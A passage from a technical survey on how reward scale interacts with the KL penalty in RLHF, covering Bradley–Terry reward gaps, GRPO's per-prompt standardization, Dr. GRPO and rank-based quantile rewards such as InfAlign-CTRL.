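If every label for a pair favours the same response, the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward gap d is −log σ(d). It is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In a dataset with one label per pair, no pair has conflicting labels of its own, so only opposite labels on similar pairs limit its gap.

The size of the gap then depends on when developers stop training and how they regularize it. The slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(d), which shrinks quickly as the gap d grows. If gradient descent acted on the gap directly, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long would add about 2.3 to it.

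Siththaranjan and colleagues make sure that a solution exists by adding λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards to the loss. For a prompt with two responses, the fitted gaps are:

| Regularization strength λ | Gap when 70% of labels agree | Gap when all labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0.85 | no finite gap |

The gap on the unanimous prompt is about three times the other gap in the first row and about seven times in the third. The ranking of the responses is the same in every row, so a developer who chose λ by the reward model's accuracy on these prompts would see no difference in accuracy between the rows. The choice would still change the effective KL coefficient, mainly on the unanimous prompt.

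Label smoothing, another common regularizer, trains the model as if each label were slightly uncertain. If the target probability is 90% instead of 100%, the reward gap that minimizes the loss for unanimous labels is log 9, or about 2.2. This gap is finite, but it is the same whether the better response is slightly or vastly better.

### Gaps that grow at different speeds

Early stopping would matter less here if all reward gaps grew at the same speed. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the speed depends on how similarly the reward model represents the two responses. The network turns each response into a vector h, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a reward. For a pair with reward gap d, the gradient for the final layer has length

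(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The size of each update is proportional to the prediction error and to the distance between the two representations, so two pairs with the same error get different updates if their distances differ. The final layer computes the reward gap as w·(h₁ − h₂), where w is its weight vector, so one gradient step on w changes the gap in proportion to the squared distance. With the same error, the gap changes four times as much for a pair whose representations are twice as far apart.

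Xie and colleagues measured distances and gradients on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs sorted by category. The reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single logical error, had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradients. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. If training ends early, a reward model may therefore have smaller reward gaps on reasoning prompts than on safety prompts, even if people label both with equal confidence.

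Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. With 80,000 training pairs from a mixed collection of feedback, NormBT raised accuracy on the reasoning category from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. No other category changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The gains suggest that distance distorts training, but they don't show that reward scales became more equal, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. NormBT also divides by the distance only once, so by the calculation above, each step on the final layer still changes a gap in proportion to the distance, compared with the square of the distance under the ordinary loss.

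The size of the reward gap between two responses can also have little to do with the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took pairs of responses from two datasets used to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and scored them again under randomly chosen prompts. The new reward gaps were still centred on the original values. Part of a gap can therefore come from features of the responses alone, such as length. If a reward model gives longer answers higher rewards, its rewards will spread more widely on prompts where the answers vary more in length. The policy will then move further from the reference on those prompts, and part of that movement will only make its answers longer.

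### A separate scale for each pair

Some researchers think that reward scales should vary more than the Bradley–Terry model allows. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that a fixed link between log-odds and reward gaps can't separate strong preferences from weak ones clearly enough. They give each pair its own scaling parameter τ and use the loss

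−τ · log σ( (r_w − r_l)/τ ) + ρτ,

where r_w is the reward of the preferred response and r_l that of the other. Training chooses τ between a floor τ₀ and a ceiling τ_max, and the constant ρ controls how readily τ rises.

If people prefer one response with probability p, the best-fitting reward gap is τ·log( p/(1−p) ). The best τ depends on the entropy of the label, −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which measures how uncertain the choice is. The best τ is the ceiling when the entropy is below −ρ and the floor when it is above −ρ. The paper plots its loss with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 5. With those values and ρ = −0.5, the two prompts from the noise example, with 88% and 62% agreement, have fitted gaps of 10 and 0.05 instead of 2 and 0.5. Both still have a utility gap of 2, so their effective KL coefficients on utility differ by a factor of 200 instead of 4.

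Because each pair has only one label, p is unknown, so τ is computed from the current reward gap during training. A pair that the model already separates well gets a large τ, which keeps the gap growing. At a gap of 8, the ordinary loss has a slope of about 0.0003, compared with 0.17 when τ = 5.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks, with labels from a known reward. The best policy's return rose from 1,325 to 1,692 on one task, from 2,918 to 3,177 on another and from 2,724 to 2,875 on the third, while the reward models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Reward models that rank pairs about equally well can therefore produce noticeably different policies. But the stated objective in these tasks has no KL penalty, so a change in the effective KL coefficient can't explain the gains.

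They also built the method into DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model). With Claude 2 as the judge, this version had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on both summarization and dialogue. On summarization, about 40% of the τ values reached the ceiling, and the average τ rose with the confidence labelers had recorded on a scale from 1 to 4, so τ does seem to track how sure people were. But people can be very sure about a trivial distinction, and the method then widens a reward gap that was already too wide for the difference in utility.

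### Diversity of the reference policy

The reward spread σ_ref(x) depends on which responses the reference policy produces, as well as on the reward function. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the variance of reward under a policy is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, that difference is small, even if labelers agree completely on which answers are good.

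Suppose a correct answer's reward is 4 higher than a wrong one's. The reward spread (standard deviation) is 2 if the reference policy is correct half the time, and 0.40 if it is correct 99% of the time. At β = 1, the effective coefficient on standardized reward is therefore 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The reward function and its effective coefficient on utility are the same in both cases. The policy moves less in the second because it has little left to improve, so a narrow reward spread doesn't prove that the reward model has compressed its scores.

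When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance on a prompt depends on how often the policy succeeds. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that the sampled variance is zero whenever all the responses in a group are correct or all are wrong. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time will get all eight samples in a group right about 92% of the time, so the sampled variance will usually be zero even though the true variance is not.

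The reward model's training data also affects how well it separates a particular policy's responses. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models to guide the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from that language model. After they normalized the reward models to a common scale, the average reward variance within prompts was 0.630 when all the pairs came from the language model and 0.314 when none did. Under a weak tilt, the divergence is proportional to this variance, so at the same β the reward model trained only on the language model's pairs would produce about twice the average divergence of the one trained on none of them.

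They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111 by compressing the true rewards while keeping their order. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across all the reward functions they tried, the rise in training reward after one epoch correlated with the variance at 0.98. A narrow spread therefore slows training and also moves the optimum closer to the reference.

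### Measurements across prompts

Several studies have measured reward spreads, mostly as averages over many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the variance of reward scores into a part between prompts and a part within them. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings.

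A difference between two prompts' average scores is an offset, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy. But it does increase the pooled standard deviation, which Ziegler and colleagues divided their rewards by. If 34% to 64% of the pooled variance lies between prompts, scaling the pooled standard deviation to 1 leaves a typical within-prompt standard deviation of 0.81 to 0.60. A coefficient of β = 0.1 would then equal 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations of within-prompt reward per nat. The figures for an actual training run could differ, because the responses in HelpSteer2 don't come from a single reference policy.

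Reward scale also depends on how developers combine several criteria into one reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them against a list of criteria. Separate scores for classes of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, varied more between responses than the weighted average of all the criteria did. Averaging lets a response's strengths offset its weaknesses. If four criteria vary independently and by the same amount, their average has half the standard deviation of each one. Averaging alone may therefore give prompts with longer lists of criteria narrower reward spreads.

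Balashankar and colleagues drew ten prompts at random from the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 responses to each from the reference policy, and plotted each response's reward score against its rank among the 100. If scores matched ranks, the points for every prompt would lie on the same straight line. For most prompts, the points clearly departed from that line, by an amount that varied with the prompt.

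The plot shows that reward distributions differ between prompts for this reward model, but it doesn't measure standard deviation, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is in their spread. Points can fall off the line because a prompt's scores are all shifted, stretched or bunched together in places, and only stretching is a difference in scale.

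## What happens when rewards are divided by their standard deviation within each prompt?

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same reward spread, and therefore the same effective KL coefficient on standardized reward. The coefficients on raw reward and on utility still differ between prompts. The result also depends on which policy's responses the standard deviation is calculated from. With responses from the reference policy, the divisor is fixed and the formula for the tilted policy still applies. GRPO uses responses from the policy being trained, so the divisor changes as the policy does, and training converges to a different policy.

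### A fixed divisor

Suppose developers measure σ_ref(x) before training and then use r(x,y)/σ_ref(x) as the reward. This is the scale identity with c(x) = 1/σ_ref(x), so the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / (β·σ_ref(x)) ).

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ_ref(x) and keeping the KL coefficient at β is equivalent to using the raw rewards with a coefficient of β·σ_ref(x). Prompts with more widely spread rewards therefore have a larger KL penalty per nat in raw-reward units, which cancels the effect of their larger reward gaps. For the earlier pair of prompts, the reward gaps of 0.5 and 2 both become 2 after division, so at β = 0.5 the optimal policy returns the better response 98% of the time on each prompt. If rewards are Gaussian, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²) on every prompt.

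If reward is true utility scaled by a(x) and shifted, the division cancels a(x), because a(x) multiplies both the reward gaps and σ_ref(x). The effective coefficient on utility is then β times the standard deviation of utility. The division corrects the distortion from noisy labels, but it also removes real differences in how much the choice of response matters. If one prompt's responses range from excellent to harmful and another's differ only in tone, both end up with the same standard deviation of reward.

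The division can also magnify the reward model's errors. If two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 0.01 apart, the division increases that gap to 2.

### Pass/fail rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation does not make the KL divergences equal across prompts. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of passing by 1 on every prompt if rewards are raw, and by 1/σ_ref if they are standardized.

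| Reference pass rate | Reward spread σ_ref | Optimal pass rate, raw | KL, raw (nats) | Optimal pass rate, standardized | KL, standardized (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.099 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 23% | 0.073 | 76% | 1.21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 73% | 0.111 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.099 | 99.6% | 0.003 | above 99.99% | 0.010 |

The Gaussian formula predicts a KL of 0.5 nats for every standardized prompt, but the actual values range from 0.010 to 4.56. The KL penalty per nat, measured in raw reward, also differs between prompts. It is 0.5 on the 50% prompt and 0.099 on the 1% prompt.

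The 1% prompt also ends with a higher pass rate than the 50% prompt. As the reference pass rate p approaches zero, its log-odds fall like log p, but the shift grows like 1/√p and eventually outweighs that fall. At β = 1, every prompt with a nonzero reference pass rate ends above 74%, and prompts that start near 15% end lowest.

That helps if the rare passes are correct solutions. But suppose the model can't solve a problem, and a bug in the checker accepts a wrong answer that the model gives once in 10,000 samples. With β = 1, raw rewards would raise that answer's share to about 0.03%, while standardized rewards would make it almost certain.

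### GRPO's moving divisor

GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt from the current policy and turns each reward r_i into an advantage,

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group ).

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, subject to a KL penalty. At the first step, the current policy is the reference policy, so the group's standard deviation estimates σ_ref(x). Once training has changed the policy, the group's standard deviation estimates the current policy's reward standard deviation, which differs from σ_ref(x).

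Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this process can come to rest. They looked for a stationary policy, one that is already optimal for the advantages computed from its own responses. They ignored clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. For very large groups, every response that keeps some probability satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − ( r(y) − μ_π ) / ( β·σ_π ) ),

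where μ_π and σ_π are the mean and standard deviation of reward under π itself. The policy appears on both sides, so the equation describes a fixed point and not a recipe for computing it. Vojnovic and Yun interpret β·σ_π as the effective regularization constant. It is the same product as for a fixed divisor, with the final policy's spread in place of the reference's.

The denominator must be positive, so no response with nonzero probability can score more than β standard deviations above the policy's average reward. At β = 0.04, which the paper gives as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, this limit forces nearly all the probability onto the best responses.

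With two possible answers, the fixed point has a closed form. If the reference gives the better answer probability p, GRPO's stationary policy gives it

[ 2β²p + 1 + √( 1 + 4β²p(1−p) ) ] / [ 2(1 + β²) ].

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap. It also covers pass/fail tasks with many responses, because all passing responses have the same reward and GRPO multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The next table compares the result with the tilted policies above. The row for groups of eight comes from solving the paper's general fixed-point condition numerically.

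| Method | β = 1, from 1% | β = 1, from 50% | β = 0.04, from 1% | β = 0.04, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, tilted policy | 2.7% | 73% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| Fixed divisor, tilted policy | 99.6% | 88% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 51% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 47% | 82% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 10% | 71% | 96% | 98% |

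At β = 0.04 the starting point hardly matters, and Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at such values the result may mainly reflect the reward. The PrAg-PO experiments seem to conflict with this, since a coefficient of 0.04 appeared to keep the policy too close to the base model. But the fixed point describes an unrestricted policy after unlimited training, and a real run may stop long before reaching it.

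### Groups of two

The standard deviation of two rewards is half the gap between them, so dividing by it gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1. The update then depends only on which reward is higher, so a gap of 0.01 produces the same update as a gap of 10.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the rewards, but if the scores are noisy, the policy can still move further on prompts where the scoring is more consistent. Vojnovic and Yun allow the reward for a response to vary from one scoring to the next, and define a margin γ as the probability that the better answer scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. The stationary policy then depends on the ratio β/γ, which acts as the effective coefficient. Suppose a noisy judge favours the better answer 88% of the time on one prompt and 62% of the time on another, giving margins of 0.76 and 0.24. At β = 0.5, starting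 from even odds, the stationary policy returns the better answer 77% of the time on the first prompt and 61% on the second.

### A different KL penalty

Part of the difference between GRPO's fixed points and the tilted policies comes from the penalty. For each sampled response, GRPO computes

π_ref/π − log( π_ref/π ) − 1.

Averaged over responses from π, this equals KL(π‖π_ref), the penalty in the RLHF objective. But training uses only its gradient, which differs from that of KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy it matches the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which has the arguments swapped. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, whereas *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARMOR* use that name for KL(π‖π_ref).

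Liu and colleagues compare the exact KL penalty with GRPO's by the coefficient each puts on a response's gradient. The coefficient is log(π/π_ref) for the exact penalty and 1 − π_ref/π for GRPO's, which never exceeds 1. If a response is 100 times as likely as under the reference, the coefficients are 4.6 and 0.99, and if it is 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop a response from becoming much more common, but strongly resists dropping one that the reference often produces.

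This is why GRPO's fixed point contains the factor 1/(1 − t) where a tilted policy has exp(t). Here t is the response's standardized reward divided by β. The two factors are nearly equal when t is close to zero. For a poor response with t = −5, GRPO's factor is 1/6 and the exponential is about 1/148, so GRPO leaves more probability on bad responses than the tilted policy does.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with each penalty, using eight responses per prompt and β = 0.5. Both penalties restrained the policy, but the one with the exact gradient kept it closer to the reference and made rewards less variable. The same β can therefore restrain the policy more or less strongly, depending on how the code computes the penalty.

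### The penalty weakens as the policy concentrates

The divisor σ_π comes from the current policy, so a prompt's effective KL coefficient changes with the policy's pass rate on that prompt. If the policy passes half the time, σ_π is 0.5 and the effective coefficient is 0.5β. At a pass rate of 99%, the coefficient is about 0.1β. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as placing a smaller weight on the penalty when a policy concentrates on one output. As the pass rate on a hard prompt increases, the coefficient first rises and then falls, because σ_π is also small when nearly every response fails.

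With the exact KL penalty, this feedback can grow without limit. For example, on a pass/fail prompt with a reference pass rate of 50%, very large groups and β = 1, the reward divided by σ_π pushes up the log-odds of passing with a strength of 1/σ_π. The penalty pulls them back with a strength of β times their change so far.

| Current pass rate | Push from reward | Pull from exact KL | Pull from GRPO's penalty |
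|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 6.9 | 499.5 |

Unless β is above about 1.5, the exact KL penalty never balances the push from the reward, so the policy keeps moving towards a pass rate of 100%. Vojnovic and Yun similarly find that with the exact KL and large groups, the optimum is a pass rate of 100% when β is small enough, and more than one solution can exist when β is large. GRPO's own penalty does balance the reward, at a pass rate of 85%, because it strongly penalizes dropping responses. Replacing it with the theoretically correct gradient while still dividing by the standard deviation would remove that safeguard.

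Small groups also limit the feedback. In a group of eight pass/fail responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, which occurs when one response gets a different reward from the other seven. So the division multiplies reward differences by at most 3.02, compared with 10 for a very large group at a pass rate of 1%. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

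Measurements from a training run reflect both limits. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in groups of eight whose rewards differed, the multiplier 1/σ averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones. But the hardest prompts produced such a group in an average of only 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights in the objective, which the paper calls a "question-level difficulty bias". This objection doesn't involve the KL penalty. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

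*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact form of the bias for pass/fail rewards. In very large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average pass rate p, while GRPO increases the average of 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is smallest at p = 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% increases GRPO's objective by 0.083, about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Going from 98% to 99% adds the same 0.083, so GRPO also puts extra weight on prompts that the model has nearly mastered.

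If training has a KL term, removing the division also changes the effective KL coefficient. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing, combined with the exact KL penalty, recovers the ordinary RLHF objective. In a group of G responses, subtracting the mean also multiplies rewards by 1 − 1/G (0.875 for groups of eight), because the mean includes each response's own reward. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it only rescales β. The effective coefficient relative to raw reward is then the same for every prompt, and the policy barely changes on hard pass/fail prompts unless β is small.

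Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, encountered this change in strength while training a driving planner with GRPO. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 1/2, and dividing by it at least doubles every reward difference. Developers had tuned β with that amplification in place, so without the division, the KL term dominates and suppresses improvement. They fixed this by subtracting the group mean and dividing by a constant c, the same for every driving scene.

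They wanted to keep differences in scale because the reward was designed to express priorities. A collision or leaving the road sets the reward to zero, while comfort, speed and progress change it by smaller amounts. After pre-training, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, and their rewards differed mainly in those smaller terms. GRPO stretched these differences until they counted as much as a collision. The results on the nuPlan driving benchmark were:

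| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score, replayed traffic | Overall score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 94.83 | 91.64 | 85.61 | 82.81 |
| GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.65 | 88.35 |
| Fixed divisor c | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 | 90.04 |

GRPO made the planner better overall but slightly worse at avoiding collisions. With the fixed divisor, collision avoidance improved and most of the gain in progress disappeared, which is expected if the raw scale reflected the designers' priorities. The planner is a small model with hand-written rewards, so the result provides little evidence about reward models whose scales nobody chose.

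Tang and colleagues state that c does not change the optimal policy. That is true of the reward term alone, but with a KL penalty, the effective KL coefficient for the raw reward is β·c, or 0.01 in their setup, where both are 0.1. By the scale identity, lowering c should loosen the penalty exactly as lowering β does. Yet they report stable scores for c from 0.0001 to 0.1 and worse results when β was too low. Since c and β affect the optimum in the same way, the difference in sensitivity probably comes from the size of the updates or from stopping before the optimum.

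In language models, the evidence on whether to remove the division is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty accurately, and the model's average score was 0.06 higher without the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to the curvature of each prompt's objective. It found that the division helped at 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

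### Prompts with little variance

Low variance can mean that a prompt's rewards contain little information, and dividing by a small standard deviation then amplifies noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied this in language models doing multi-turn tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and web shopping. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by within-prompt reward variance and measured the gradients from reward and regularization separately. The reward gradient grew steadily with variance. The regularization gradient, which combines the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, was about the same in all six groups, so it had the most influence where variance was lowest.

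They connect this imbalance to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt. They argue that this happens because regularization pushes reasoning in the same general direction on every prompt, and weak rewards can't counteract it.

Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the weak gradients, but it can also amplify noise. Wang and colleagues prove that when advantages only subtract the mean, the reward gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation. After the division, that limit no longer shrinks with the variance, so a prompt whose rewards differ only by chance can still produce a large update. In their measurements, substantial reward gradients persist near zero variance "despite carrying almost no useful signal".

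A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained four times on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to test whether the variance of rewards within a prompt matters for learning. Each run updated only on the prompts in one quarter of the variance ranking. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the highest variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two.

The remedy they propose is the opposite of standardization. At each step, they rank the prompts by reward variance and keep only the top ones that together account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. With GRPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%. On FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, it lowered the rate from 70.9% to 67.9%. Variance there was similar across prompts, so the filter had little basis for choosing among them. In tests that made the ice more unpredictable, filtering lost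 its advantage once 80% or more of the movement was random. Luck had become a major source of variance, so high variance no longer showed that some responses were better than others.

Wang and colleagues also tested different strengths of the KL penalty. This changed how varied the reasoning was, but rarely made the reasoning depend more on the prompt or clearly improved performance. For their tasks, the choice of prompts mattered more than the KL coefficient.

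### Training without a KL term

A reward scale can only act as a KL coefficient if training has a KL penalty, but several recent methods for training on checkable answers omit it. According to Liu and colleagues, most RLHF methods still include the penalty, but DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops it to improve performance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that Dr. GRPO removes the KL term, the division by the standard deviation, and a normalization for response length. GRPO and Dr. GRPO may therefore differ in several ways at once when they are compared. Ge and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis, citing two 2025 studies in which removing it made training faster and improved results.

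Other methods keep the KL penalty. ProRL, also from 2025, combines it with periodic resets of the reference policy, which Liu and colleagues credit with preventing overfitting and keeping long runs stable. By the earlier calculation, each reset also lets the policy move further from the original reference. *Plan-R1* kept a penalty of 0.1 because its planner had to keep driving like a human. Developers may train their largest models differently from these published research methods.

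Setting a nonzero β doesn't always penalize divergence from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues show that when the KL term is coded by adding log(π/π_ref) for each sampled response directly to the loss, the term's average gradient is zero. In their experiment with β = 0.5, training curves with this term were nearly indistinguishable from curves without any KL term.

When β is zero, the effective KL coefficient is zero however the rewards are scaled, and dividing the rewards doesn't change which policy is best on a prompt. The division only changes how much weight each prompt gets during training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* accordingly notes that GRPO and Dr. GRPO both end with every prompt solved but distribute training effort differently along the way.

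## What happens when rewards are replaced by their ranks within each prompt?

Even after standardization, reward distributions can have different shapes on different prompts, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can still vary. Replacing each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses also removes differences in shape. If rewards are continuous, all prompts then have the same reward distribution, so a given β produces the same KL divergence on each.

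### The quantile reward

The quantile reward of a response is the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

q(x,y) = P( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), where y′ is a random response from π_ref(·|x).

A response that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses has a quantile reward of 0.9, whether its raw reward is 3 or 300. The calibrated reward of Balashankar and colleagues differs only in counting ties as half, so the two rewards are equal when ties have probability zero.

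For continuous rewards, the quantile reward q of reference responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. For any a between 0 and 1, there is a raw reward t that a fraction a of reference responses don't exceed. A reference response has q at most a exactly when its raw reward is at most t, which happens with probability a. Since this holds for every a, q is uniform, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29.

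Changing the scale of a prompt's rewards, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, doesn't change q because the responses stay in the same order. Ranks therefore remove distortions that standardization can't, such as the uneven compression caused by disagreement between labelers, as long as the distortion preserves that order. If pooling has reversed the order, as in the Pell Grant example, the ranks are reversed too.

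### One normalizer for every prompt

Since q is uniform, the normalizer Z is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

It contains nothing that depends on the prompt. The formulas for K(λ) from earlier, with λ = 1/β, give the KL divergence of the tilted policy:

KL = 1/( β(1 − exp(−1/β)) ) − 1 − log[ β( exp(1/β) − 1 ) ].

For β of 0.1 or less, this is almost exactly log(1/β) − 1. At β = 0.1 it is 1.30 nats on every prompt.

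| β | Average quantile reward at the optimum | KL, quantile reward (nats) | KL, raw Gaussian reward with σ_ref = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.61 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 500,000 |

If rewards are raw and Gaussian, cutting β by a factor of ten multiplies the KL divergence by 100. With quantile rewards, the same cut adds only about 2.3 nats once β is small, so a poorly chosen β does less harm.

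The second column is also the policy's win rate, the probability that its response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards are continuous and the training reward is any fixed function Φ of the calibrated reward, the optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence depend only on Φ and β, not the reward model or the reference policy. The same is true if each policy's output is the best or the worst of N sampled responses. But wins in the theorem are determined by the reward model used in training. People may agree with that model more on some prompts than on others, so equal win rates across prompts don't guarantee equal improvements in people's judgment.

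### The coefficient varies within a prompt

Unlike standardization, ranking changes β by a different factor at each reward level. A small raw reward gap Δ near r becomes a quantile gap of p(r)·Δ, where p(r) is the density of the reference policy's rewards at r. The effective KL coefficient on raw reward there is therefore β/p(r).

On a prompt with Gaussian rewards, this coefficient is 2.5·β·σ_ref at the mean, 18.5·β·σ_ref two standard deviations above it, and 226·β·σ_ref three standard deviations above it. The factor σ_ref corrects for differences in reward scale between prompts, as standardization does. The growing multiplier discourages the policy from pursuing very high rewards, because few reference responses score higher and a further increase in reward barely improves a response's rank.

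Applying a function f to the quantile reward q can give the rewards a chosen distribution. Matrenok and colleagues show that the normalizer for f(q) is ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt, which is again the same for all prompts. If f is s times the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the new rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s on every prompt, and the KL divergence is s²/(2β²). If f is the logarithm, the tilted policy equals best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the highest-scoring one, with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, N is 11 and the divergence is 1.49 nats. The plain quantile reward gives a similar policy, with a divergence of 1.30 nats.

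At small β, the choice of f often matters little because only the top of the distribution counts. Matrenok and colleagues prove that smooth, strictly increasing functions with finite values and a nonzero slope at q = 1 lead to nearly the same policy once β is rescaled by that slope. However, none of these functions restores the differences between prompts. If the original rewards formed two distant clusters on one prompt and a narrow band on another, the transformed rewards have the same distribution on both, set by the developer's choice of f.

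### InfAlign-CTRL

Ranking has a justification besides normalization. A policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate over the reference, so maximizing it under a KL penalty is the right procedure if win rate is the goal. Balashankar and colleagues start from there and ask what to maximize when the deployed system will sample several responses and keep one. Their algorithm, InfAlign-CTRL, works as follows:

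1. Draw K responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. During training, estimate a new response's calibrated reward as the share of those K responses that it beats, counting ties as half.
3. Apply a function Φ suited to the way the system will be used.
4. Train with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and the usual KL penalty.

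For plain sampling, Φ leaves the calibrated reward u unchanged. For best-of-4, Φ(u) = exp(10u), which puts most of the incentive on the highest ranks. Worst-of-4 models an attacker who retries until an unsafe answer appears. In that case, Φ(u) = −exp(−10u), which mainly penalizes the lowest ranks.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibrated reward estimated from K samples is within √( log(2/δ)/(2K) ) of the true value for all responses to a prompt at once. With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.136. At β = 0.05, an error that large would multiply a response's weight by 15. Typical errors are smaller. At a true rank of 0.95, the standard error is 0.022, which changes the weight by a factor of about 1.5. A response that beats all 100 samples gets a score of 1 however good it is, so the estimate gives the policy no signal for choosing among responses in roughly the top 1%. Sampling and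 scoring took about 29% of total training time.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and the Reddit summarization data, with K = 100 and β from 0.01 to 0.09. The policy and the reward models were versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model. A larger PaLM-2 model, whose choices matched the human labels 76% to 78% of the time, judged the responses. The baselines were PPO on raw rewards, two methods that imitate best-of-N sampling (BonBon and BOND), and IPO, a method related to DPO.

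With plain sampling, InfAlign-CTRL had a higher win rate than the baselines at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best baselines on summarization. With the exponential functions, it beat the best baseline by up to 3% on best-of-4 helpfulness, 8% on best-of-4 summarization and 5% on worst-of-4 harmlessness.

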